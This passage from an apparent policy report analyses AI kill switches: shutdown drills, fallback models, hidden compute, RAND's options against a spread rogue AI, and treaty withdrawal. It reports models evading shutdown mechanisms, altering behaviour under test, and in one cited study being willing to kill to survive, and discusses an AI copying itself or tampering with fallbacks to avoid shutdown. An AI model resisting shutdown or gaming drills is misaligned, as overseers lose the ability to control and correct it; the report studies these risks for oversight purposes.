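| 45 | Essential users move to an older model at another site, and training jobs save their state | |
| 50 | Staff disable the backup generators | |
| 55 | The first hall stops, and the others follow at five-minute intervals | |
| 75 | The last hall stops | Execution: 35 minutes after the order |
| 90 | Observers have read the meters in every hall | Confirmation: 15 minutes after the last hall stops |
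| 95 | The utility opens the substation breaker for an hour, to show that no backup supply restarts the racks | |
| 155 | The utility closes the breaker, and engineers begin the restart | |
| 515 | All five halls are working again | Restart: 6 hours after the breaker closes |

The site passes, because the last hall stops 35 minutes after the order and the limit is 60. But a dangerous AI system could have kept running for 75 minutes after the alarm. Staff spend 10 of those minutes saving work and disabling generators while every chip is still running. In a real emergency, they should be willing to lose any training progress made since the last routine save, and a later drill should require them to shut down without saving first.

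The observers need meters in each hall, because a single meter at the gate could easily miss chips that are still running. Pumps and lights still draw some electricity after the racks stop, and 10 megawatts of it would be only 2% of the site's normal supply. At Colossus 2's efficiency, however, 10 megawatts could run about 11,700 H100-equivalents.

The drill costs the example site about $3.2 million. The site is without grid power for only an hour, but its halls are out of use for an average of seven and a half hours, mostly because of the restart. Leaving the site idle costs about $430,000 an hour, at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt and if the owner writes off the whole cost evenly over five years. Reducing the hour without power to ControlAI's five minutes would therefore save only about $400,000.

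Penalties for refusing a drill would have to be larger than that. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would not require companies to practise shutdowns. If officials added drills to the rules under the bill, the fine for missing one would be at most $2 million a day. The owner in the example could skip the drill, pay one day's fine and still save more than $1 million. It might not have to pay anything, since the bill waives fines for minor violations corrected within 30 days.

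### Safe fallback for essential users

As more hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend on AI, shutting it down could become dangerous, so officials may hesitate to do it. Safe fallback means arranging in advance for users to switch to an older, weaker model that its developer trusts more, or to a system without AI. Hospitals keep generators for a similar reason. The US House of Representatives bill would have officials consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version.

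When Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, but sessions already in progress ended in errors, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An error is a small nuisance for someone asking a chatbot a question, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. Drills should therefore interrupt some long tasks, using copies of the data, and check whether the older model or a person can continue them.

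The older model also needs somewhere to run. Suppose other datacentres have spare capacity equal to 20% of what the stopped service normally uses, and the older model needs a quarter as much computing for each request. Those datacentres could then handle about 80% of the usual requests. The developer would have to decide beforehand which users go without, and a list of essential users is likely to grow quickly once companies learn it exists. In a coordinated stop, the spare capacity at other sites may also be unavailable, so some customers will need a fallback that uses no AI.

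Customers also need to prepare. A bank's fraud detector built around a new model may perform badly with an old one unless the bank has tested the combination and adjusted the detector's instructions. The bank may also need more staff on duty while it uses the weaker model. A developer that only redirects requests to the old model could report that every customer still had a service, even though the bank was missing half of the fraud.

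If an AI system has broken into the developer's network, it may have tampered with the older model kept as a fallback, or with the software that directs requests to that model. The developer should keep a verified copy of the fallback model offline and load it from there during the drill.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose each attempt to stop a site fails with probability *p*. The chance of ten passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^10, which is about 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten passes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

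| Passes in a row | Highest failure rate they allow | Time needed at two drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 years |
| 20 | 14% | 10 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 30 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 150 years |

The hotline's operators can collect 299 results in under two weeks. An AI company can do the same for its alarms and telephone lines, but not for whole sites. It could test individual halls more often, and monthly tests at a site with 20 halls would produce 240 results a year. But the halls probably share staff and control software, so one bad update could make all 20 fail together. This makes 240 passes much weaker evidence than 240 independent ones would be.

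A single failure in ten drills raises the plausible failure rate to as much as 39%. If engineers find the cause and repair it, they have in effect built a new switch and should start counting again. The repair may well be more useful than a pass, which is a reason not to punish companies that fail a drill and report it honestly. ControlAI proposes penalties for noncompliance, and a regulator could sensibly reserve them for companies that refuse to take part or conceal the result.

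Coordinated stops need very reliable sites. If each of 30 sites stops successfully 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, all 30 will stop only 74% of the time. In an emergency, a single failure might leave running the site that most needed to stop.

These calculations also assume that the real shutdown resembles the drill. An announced drill does not test how the datacentre handles a surprise, because the company can put its best engineers on duty and postpone delicate work. Holding the drill at a random time within a month helps. The grid operator still needs some warning, but it can keep the time secret from the datacentre's staff.

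A drill with a cooperative operator also does not test what happens when an operator refuses. To test whether officials know what to do next, the organisers could secretly tell the site manager to demand a written order or stop answering the telephone. This would not show whether a manager who refused in a real shutdown, with a customer threatening to sue, would give way.

The AI system might cooperate with a drill as well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect evidence that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test, and that some have evaded shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. A model that would resist a real shutdown might therefore allow a drill, especially if it could see the drill on the company's calendar. Developers could hide their plans from the model, but it could still guess that a shutdown was a drill if earlier ones had ended after an hour. Drills are therefore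 better evidence of how breakers and people will perform than of how the AI system will behave. Some drills should use only equipment that the system cannot reach, such as a manual breaker.

### Drills between rival states

A state that can stop another's datacentres will want the owner to believe that the switch works, but demonstrating it may teach the owner how to block it. If the switch relies on a secret flaw in the datacentre's software, the owner's engineers can study the first demonstration and repair the flaw. A chip operating licence is much safer to demonstrate because its design can be public. Only the private key is secret, and the switch holder reveals nothing about it by declining to sign a new licence. Rivals that intend to hold drills should therefore choose a switch that still works when the owner knows exactly how it is built.

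Drills also need not stop a whole site. The two sides could jointly choose a few hundred chips at random and give them short licences that expire during the drill, since an ordinary weekly licence might take days to run out. If 1% of the chips would fail to shut down, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling would also work for fuses that destroy chips. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, burning out 299 would cost about $9 million, a small sum compared with the cost of a large site.

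But an owner that had secretly defeated the locks could switch its chips off during the drill and pretend the locks had stopped them. Selecting chips at random would not expose this, because every chip in the sample would stop. The inspectors would have to take some of the chips to their own laboratory and try to run them without a licence. The owner would have to give up those chips and trust the inspectors not to learn anything else from them.

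A drill between rivals could also look like an attack. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. If American datacentres stopped without explanation, officials in Washington would have to consider whether China was starting a conflict. Even a domestic drill could worry a rival. Its analysts might see in satellite images that a large site's cooling had shut down, and suspect that the owner had moved the chips somewhere secret.

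A tested line of communication would reduce this danger. Players in all four RAND exercises said they would want a back channel to China about rogue AI. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic channels and contacts between experts, like the "red phones" of the Cold War. Before a drill, each side could announce a window of a few days in which the drill would take place and the largest share of chips that would stop. It could send a coded message when the drill began.

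Advance notice creates a different risk, because a state could disguise a real shutdown as a drill, and the owner might lose an hour waiting for the chips to come back. If drills never involved more than, say, a tenth of the chips, the owner would know at once that a larger stop was not a drill. The switch holder could also give signed restart licences to a third country beforehand, so that the owner would not depend on the holder's goodwill to end the drill. With Petrie's design, this would work only if the chips stayed powered on, because they need new signatures whenever they reboot.

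Both governments would probably want to suspend drills during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, because a misunderstanding would be most dangerous then. The last successful test of the switch might be many months old by the time either government considered a real shutdown.

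## What a shutdown does not reach

Even if a shutdown stopped every chip at every declared site, undeclared chips would keep running. Copies of AI models would remain on other machines, factories would keep making chips, and researchers would still have their knowledge.

A secret project with 1% of the world's compute is a minor competitor while the other 99% is running, but it would be the largest AI project in the world after a complete shutdown. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 100,000 hidden chips, which would provide little strategic advantage under Plan A but might provide a lot if everyone else had given up their compute.

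### How small can a hidden site be?

MIRI's draft treaty sets its threshold for monitored sites at 16 H100s, so MIRI had to judge how small a site a search could find. The table lists those judgements, with the electricity each site's chips would use at Colossus 2's efficiency. The last column shows how long each site would take to perform 10^24 operations, the amount of computing at which the treaty would prohibit a training run.

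| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Could other states find it? | Electricity for the chips | Time to reach the treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and the site is often public knowledge | 85 megawatts | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably, with intelligence agencies | 8.5 megawatts | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.9 megawatts | 12 days |
| 100 | It may be quite difficult | 85 kilowatts | 4 months |
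| 16 | Harder still | 14 kilowatts | 2 years |

The times extend MIRI's calculation for 16 H100s, which assumes the chips run at half their peak speed. MIRI chose 16 partly because that many chips would take two years to reach the limit, which is impractically long for a training run. But a site of 1,000 chips, which other states might well miss, could exceed the limit in under two weeks. The limit is far below what leading companies use, so exceeding it would not by itself produce a dangerous system.

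An honest government can find chips on its own territory by requiring owners to report them, checking distributors' sales records, interviewing technicians who build datacentres, and sending the police after smugglers. If the government were dishonest, it would do none of this, and the other parties would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

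*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by MIRI's Peter Barnett, describes how chips might go missing before an agreement begins. Smuggled chips often leave no formal records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips in advance, and some may have large numbers in military datacentres that they refuse to open. The paper also points out that a state that has declared all its chips must still convince its rivals that it has.

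### Plan A's estimate of a secret project

Under Plan A, the two countries would look for chips as well as buildings. *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would trace chips outside the giant datacentres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The countries would miss about 1.5% of existing chips.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much AI compute China could hide without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming that both the diversion and the American search were competent, the project's 80% interval for the hidden share was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Its middle estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

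Hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be hard. At Colossus 2's efficiency, they would need almost 1,300 megawatts, which is more than New Carlisle uses. China could spread them over 150 sites of 10,000 each, but it would then have to keep all 150 sites secret. Newer chips will need less electricity, which would make them easier to hide. The AI Futures Project also considered a Chinese project built under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply it without conspicuous new power lines.

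*Introducing Plan A* reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The illustrative formula used earlier for a collapsed agreement gives a similar figure. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. If one of those companies would have needed 12 months to reach superintelligence, and research speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.7, the secret project would need 12 × 30^0.7 months, or nearly 11 years.

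This result depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 0.4, the project would need slightly under four years, because having few chips would slow it less. The formula also assumes that the project gets no help from anyone else's research.

The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 10% chance that a secret project matches top human experts before 2040 undetected. It considers a breakdown of the agreement much more likely. But if the agreement breaks down and both sides shut off their declared sites, a secret project that had been too small to matter might suddenly be ahead.

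### Objections to the estimate

One commenter on LessWrong objects that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is an enormous amount of computing. On the commenter's figures, a human brain performs about one petaFLOP per second (a million billion calculations), so the hidden chips could run at least 1.5 million brains. A secret project that discovered a design as efficient as the brain might not need a decade. The AI Futures Project replied that sudden improvements of this kind are rare, especially in projects with much less compute than the leaders. People have long tried to copy the brain's methods without success, and there is no obvious reason Plan A would change that.

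Algorithms can leak to a secret project even if chips cannot. The project could read the research that companies publish under Plan A, and might rediscover the forbidden methods. This is one reason the plan relies on adding chips, which keeps a secret project further behind while the declared chips are running. A shutdown would remove most of that advantage.

The evidence can also be ambiguous. If the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, as in the scenario, a 0.75% discrepancy in the records would amount to 1.5 million, which could be an accounting error or a secret project. Officials would be reluctant to accuse a nuclear power of cheating over a discrepancy of less than 1%.

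The estimate also assumes that the agreement starts in time. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had automated much of the programming in AI research. He adds that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller concern for now. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might be able to organise that, but it could hardly keep it secret.

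### Copies of the weights

*The Closing Window* estimates that a leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. MIRI's treaty would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have about 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is just about enough to hold such a model.

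A company cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model, even if it has. Training spreads many copies of the weights across machines, and engineers save more copies as it runs. Inspectors could keep tamper-proof logs, but somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do this most easily. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a company has published its weights, thousands of people may have copies.

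Plan A would try to prevent copies from leaving. Guards would search people for storage devices, and the datacentres' connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. A one-terabyte model would take 20 years to send at about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem. A site that served millions of customers would need a much faster connection, so it would probably also have to inspect what it sent out. These precautions would do nothing about copies that left before the agreement.

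Each surviving copy can do only as much work as its chips allow. A copy on 16 chips could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, but would contribute little to a research programme that needs millions of chips. Shutting down the declared sites therefore limits what people can do with a stolen model, even though it cannot retrieve the model.

### Do AI systems interfere with being shut down?

An AI system might also copy itself to other machines, or obstruct the people trying to stop it. Training could favour this behaviour even in a system with nothing like a fear of death, because a system trained to finish tasks will usually finish more of them if it keeps running.

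In tests, some models have evaded shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, according to the work on loss-of-control warning levels. A columnist in Fortune (2026) cites research at Anthropic in which AI systems were willing to kill to survive, though nobody was in danger. These results show that developers cannot assume their systems will allow a shutdown, but behaviour in a staged test is weak evidence of how often a system would resist in ordinary use.

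The break-in at Hugging Face happened outside a test environment, so it is stronger evidence about escape. But it does not show that OpenAI's agents were trying to avoid being switched off, and OpenAI was still able to suspend its training afterwards.

A model cannot resist shutdown at a site once the chips there lose power, but it could act before then, for example by copying itself to another site. A shutdown plan should therefore assume that a capable system may have had some warning, and include a search for copies elsewhere.

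### RAND's options for a system that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if that search came too late. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a local cutoff trivial, assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper covers only measures that might work worldwide and that the US could take alone at short notice.

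The most violent of these is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. For this to be worthwhile, Vermeer argues, four things would have to be true:

- the pulses would have to damage enough of the equipment the AI depends on;
- the US would need enough suitable weapons;
- the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it;
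- other nuclear powers would have to refrain from striking back.

Vermeer concludes that disabling datacentres with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions may not be viable, and that cutting the power would probably be better where the targets are known. A windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and many datacentres are built in a similar way. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, which would look exactly like a nuclear first strike to other governments.

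The US could instead try to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. The networks that carry most long-distance traffic could stop exchanging the information they use to route data, but the US would need to control nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad. The US might more easily disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But many names would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet looks infeasible, because it has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links.

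Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would seriously disrupt hospitals, banks and utilities.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI tools against the rogue system. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete it. These tools would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI while staying under human control, and Vermeer is unsure whether both are possible at once. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

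The main advantage of those hunting a rogue AI would be access to whole datacentres, while the AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. A government that shut down all its datacentres would lose that advantage. It might therefore be sensible to keep one or two trusted sites isolated but ready to restart, which the plan would have to allow for in advance.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, but doubts that even this would be enough. The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to datacentres. The conclusions therefore don't cover kill switches in general, but they are a good argument for using those local measures early.

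### Factories and replacement chips

If a shutdown is meant to stop a rival state, the chips that state can still make may matter more than the copies it has kept. A quantitative model of sabotage between the US and China, published in July 2026, estimates how long attacks on compute would delay each country's progress towards superintelligence. It combines a forecast of chip supply with the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, then removes some of the compute.

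The author varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip supply, and whether it struck once or repeatedly.

| Attack | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing compute once | Very little | New chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Attack the chip supply only | Nearly ten times as long at its peak | Most of the compute has yet to be built, but the effect fades once the defender has enough chips |
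| Do both once | A similar peak, but attacks stay effective for longer | The defender depends more on future chips |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute every month | Much longer | Few chips are made, and most of those are destroyed |

Overall, the author suggests thinking of such attacks as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. No case produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

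Destroying 90% of a country's compute achieves little if its factories survive and its stock was growing fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to triple its stock every year. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves the factories untouched. If the country keeps building as planned, it regains its original 100 units in about seven months. It adds 200 units in the first year, which brings it to 210 instead of 300. After two years it has 810 instead of 900, or 90% of what it would have had without the attack.

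The defender can also offset its losses by reallocating its surviving chips. In one version of the model, the government gives nine-tenths of them to its leading company, which uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the combined attack on datacentres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. The same could happen after a shutdown that missed some sites.

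The model assumes that the defender keeps building at any cost, but private investors might well refuse to pay for datacentres that are repeatedly bombed. It also assumes that AI can greatly speed up its own development. If either assumption is wrong, the delays could be longer. But the attacks would be very hard to carry out, because there would be at least several dozen targets. China would have more targets to hit than the US, and its forces would be less able to reach them. China would also hurt itself by attacking the American chip supply, because it depends on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips.

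If every new chip had a lock, a shutdown under an agreement could outlast the effects of a single strike, much as if the rival kept destroying new chips. But a government that had abandoned the agreement could order its factories to leave the locks out, so the agreement would need a way to stop the factories as well as the datacentres.

### Better algorithms

Even if no new chips appeared, developers would learn to do more with the chips they had. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

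If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, and a shutdown leaves a share *s* of the original compute, developers make up for the loss in *t* years, where

*g^t = 1 / s*, so *t = log(1 / s) / log(g)*.

With a sixfold gain each year and 1% of the compute remaining, *t* is log(100) / log(6), or about 2.6 years. By then, the remaining 1% could train a model as capable as any the whole stock could have trained on the day of the shutdown.

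| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10% of compute remains | 1% remains | 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The twofold row shows what might happen if an agreement slowed the gain. Governments could restrict research, and a shutdown would also slow progress because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The faster rates come from an industry with millions of chips. A secret project working alone with 1% of them would surely improve its algorithms more slowly, which is why the AI Futures Project expects it to need more than a decade. The faster rows apply better if research continues elsewhere and the results leak, or if researchers have a backlog of untested ideas.

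Better algorithms also make hidden sites more useful. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year would cut that to 16 chips in under five years. MIRI's threshold for declaring a site would then be too high, and governments would have to look for groups of chips so small that they would have little hope of finding them.

A ban on research would be difficult to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and governments might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing people will achieve much less.

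### Which gaps are growing

*The Closing Window* identifies four trends that could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI. Chips are spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most are still in American datacentres, but the number in smaller countries is rising quickly. Researchers are publishing better ways to train a model across separate sites. Companies are trying to automate AI research. They are also building more capable models, any of which might prove dangerous and impossible to delete with any certainty that it was gone.

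Some of these changes would be easier to undo than others. Barnett considers it difficult to recover chips once they have spread widely, but almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model. Governments that refused to admit inspectors could later change their minds. Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early.

Barnett's first recommendation is to track existing chips. Governments would look for stockpiles at home and abroad, act against smuggling, and encourage small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. They would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report on their models' capabilities, and begin talks between the US and China.

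It makes sense to start by tracking chips, because tracking is fairly cheap and hidden chips make most of the other problems worse. Better algorithms and methods for spreading out a training run are more dangerous when there is plenty of unmonitored hardware to use them on.

However, Barnett rates the spread of chips as easier to reverse than the creation of a dangerous model, and none of the five recommendations would stop a company from training such a model. Reporting requirements might give a government some warning, but it would still have to act before the training run finished. Otherwise, the model could exist before the government had completed its register of chips.

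## Why a switch may fail when an agreement falters

A shutdown can fail even if every lock and breaker works, because the government that holds the switch may act too late, too early or not at all. To see when each is likely, suppose the US and China have a deal like Plan A in 2033. Each can stop the other's post-deal chips by withholding operating licences, and can have the chips destroyed if talks fail. The deal then weakens over several months. Inspectors find something odd, the governments argue about it, one gives notice that it will leave, and finally neither keeps to the rules.

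### When acting pays

Officials who suspect a rival of serious cheating, such as starting an intelligence explosion in secret, can make two mistakes. They can shut down a rival that was keeping the agreement, or they can leave alone a rival that was breaking it. Let *C* be the cost of a needless shutdown, *L* the loss from failing to act, and *p* the chance of serious cheating, as the officials see it. If they act, their expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If they do nothing, it is *p* × *L*. Acting therefore pays only if

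*p > C / (C + L)*

The units are arbitrary, so the table sets *L* at 100. The examples are only meant to give a feel for the numbers.

| Cost of a needless shutdown (*C*) | What might cost this much | Belief needed before acting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days' suspension that the rival tolerates | 1% |
| 10 | Several weeks' suspension, with some retaliation | 9% |
| 50 | Losing most of one's own new datacentres | 33% |
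| 300 | A serious chance of war | 75% |

Dependence on AI raises *C*. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers what happens if a large share of economic activity relies on a few dozen huge campuses. It treats this dependence as a reason to defend them, but the dependence also gives a government reason to hesitate before inviting retaliation against its own campuses. Under Plan A, countries would depend more on AI every year, so the switch would become harder to use as the race it is meant to prevent sped up.

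If retaliation is certain, the threshold rises further, because the switch holder loses its own datacentres even when its suspicion is correct. Suppose that unchecked cheating would do 100 units of damage and retaliation would do 50. Stopping a real cheat then prevents only 50 units of damage on balance, so *L* falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. If retaliation would do 100 units of damage, acting has no net benefit, and officials should not use the switch even if they are certain that the other side is cheating. Davidson's fear that no government would carry out Plan A's threat amounts to a fear that *C* will get this high.

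Officials may also come to think that *L* is small. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans on a wide range of tasks, would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. If this view led officials to lower their estimate of *L* from 100 to 25, with *C* at 50, they would need to be 67% sure of cheating instead of 33%.

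A switch that does little harm to the country using it has the opposite fault. If *C* is 1, a government that thinks there is a 5% chance of serious cheating has a reason to act before inspectors have found anything, and the US and China would have to trust each other fairly well to put the chance that low. *C* could even be negative. A country that used less AI than its rival might expect a general shutdown to leave it relatively stronger, and would then have a motive to start one even if nobody had cheated.

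### A disputed violation

Suppose that American officials begin with a 5% suspicion that China is cheating, and that acting is worthwhile only if their estimate exceeds 33%. Inspectors then find that China's chip records are 0.75% short. The officials think such a gap is five times as likely if China is cheating as if it is not, so their estimate rises to about 21% and they wait. A site then turns inspectors away, which they consider three times as likely if China is cheating. Their estimate rises to 44%, which is high enough to justify acting.

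A government with a lower *C* would have acted on the missing records. If China depended less on AI and its threshold was 9%, it would act on a 21% suspicion, while the Americans would not. The agreement therefore needs some way to deal with governments responding differently to the same evidence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A describes in detail how the US and China would monitor each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but gives almost no detail on how they would settle a disagreement short of destruction. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a promising method in 2031 for AI systems to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators are alarmed because safety tests examine a model before its release and would not cover what it learned later. The US president telephones Xi Jinping,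 they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts it too.

The critic thinks an agreement should leave the parties less to fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to. The critic asks whether Plan A amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A tie-breaking rule may also be hard to agree on, because any rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither government would happily give other countries the deciding vote.

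The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one that worked. Even without one, it argued, governments that improvised case by case, with AI research in public view and each other's compute at risk, would do better than governments do now.

This is a reasonable answer to somebody comparing Plan A with no agreement, but the critic's main worry is that the governments would never sign. To a head of state, a rival's power to cripple the economy is a much more definite danger than losing control of AI. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI, or fall under an erratic leader. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show incoming missiles, and each side knows that the other has radar. There is no such clear signal for an intelligence explosion, because the warning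 would come from experts who disagree.

A default rule might settle many disputes without a casting vote. Nobody would use a new training method until both governments agreed it was safe. The drawback is that either government could block useful research to extract a concession. But a blocked method would do much less harm than a destroyed datacentre, and the rule would probably have settled the 2031 quarrel before it reached the president.

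### Waiting for better evidence

Officials usually want more evidence before doing something drastic, and it may well arrive too late. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a project using all of the world's compute in 2033 would need about two weeks to reach superintelligence. This example assumes that a cheat would also need two weeks, which is generous to the cheat. It also assumes that a shutdown on day 1 would prevent the whole loss of 100, that a shutdown on day 14 would prevent none of it, and that the benefit falls evenly in between. *C* stays at 50. The last column is an invented but plausible history of what the officials believe.

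| Day | Loss that a shutdown can still prevent | Belief needed before acting pays | What officials believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 37% | 21% |
| 7 | 50 | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 29 | 64% | 60% |
| 13 | 7 | 88% | 85% |

The officials become steadily more certain, but the benefit of acting declines at least as fast as the evidence improves. Each day they correctly judge that a shutdown is not yet worthwhile, so they never act, even though nobody has lost their nerve.

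A slow switch makes this worse. Week-long licences have 3.5 days left on average, so even a decision on the first day would prevent only 75 of the 100, and the threshold would start at 40% instead of 33%.

### Notice of withdrawal

A state that wants to leave an agreement can often do so lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how comparable treaties end and what an AI agreement should copy from them. The treaties' provisions for ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early, and none lists conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose.

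| Agreement | Notice a state must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after which the treaty ended for everyone | Japan gave notice, after several parties had broken the treaty in spirit or outright |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea left in 2003, though many states do not accept that it did |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The US left in 2002 |
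| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody has left, but the US and Russia accuse each other of violations |
| START (1991) and New START (2010) | Six months, then three | Russia suspended its part in New START before the treaty expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, and not in the first three years | The US left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year, and not during an armed conflict | Nobody has left, but no nuclear power ever joined |

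The survey also covers the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol. Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three.

States can stop honouring an agreement without formally withdrawing from it. Russia suspended its participation in New START, alleging American non-compliance, but did not withdraw. Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow had never left. Planners who wait for formal notice of withdrawal before preparing a response could therefore never prepare one.

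Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits the compute used to train any one AI system. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the limit could safely rise. If the parties then rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

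The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a datacentre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind but has now bought enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting construction. Members that gave notice when construction began would need to be free of the limit by the time it finished. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months, but Finke also cites Epoch AI for a leading datacentre built in about four. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements, but Finke warns that faster construction could make even this too long.

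The calculation fits the case Finke chose, in which the threat comes from outside and no member can switch off another's chips. If outsiders posed no threat, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Even without the clause, the general law of treaties would allow a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

In the imagined 2033 agreement, a four-month notice period would be dangerous. Suppose that China gives notice and the Americans conclude that it is 80% likely to start racing as soon as it is free to, far above their threshold of 33%. If their right to withhold licences ends with the agreement, they can use the switch only during those four months, so they have a strong reason to use it then. China can foresee this, so it would be wiser for it to break the locks quietly and leave without notice, which is what a notice period is supposed to prevent.

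The parties could avoid most of this by separating the switch from membership. A state could leave the agreement at any time, but its post-deal chips would still need the rival's signature until it had dismantled them. The US would lose nothing by waiting out the notice period, and China could leave openly with the chips it had when it joined. China would have to trust the US not to shut the chips down anyway, and the arrangement would be only as secure as the locks on the chips. But it seems much better than a switch that stops working when a state's withdrawal takes effect.

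### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and promised not to make nuclear weapons. In 1992, UN inspectors from the IAEA found that its account of how much plutonium it had separated did not match their samples. The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused. On 12 March 1993, it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty.

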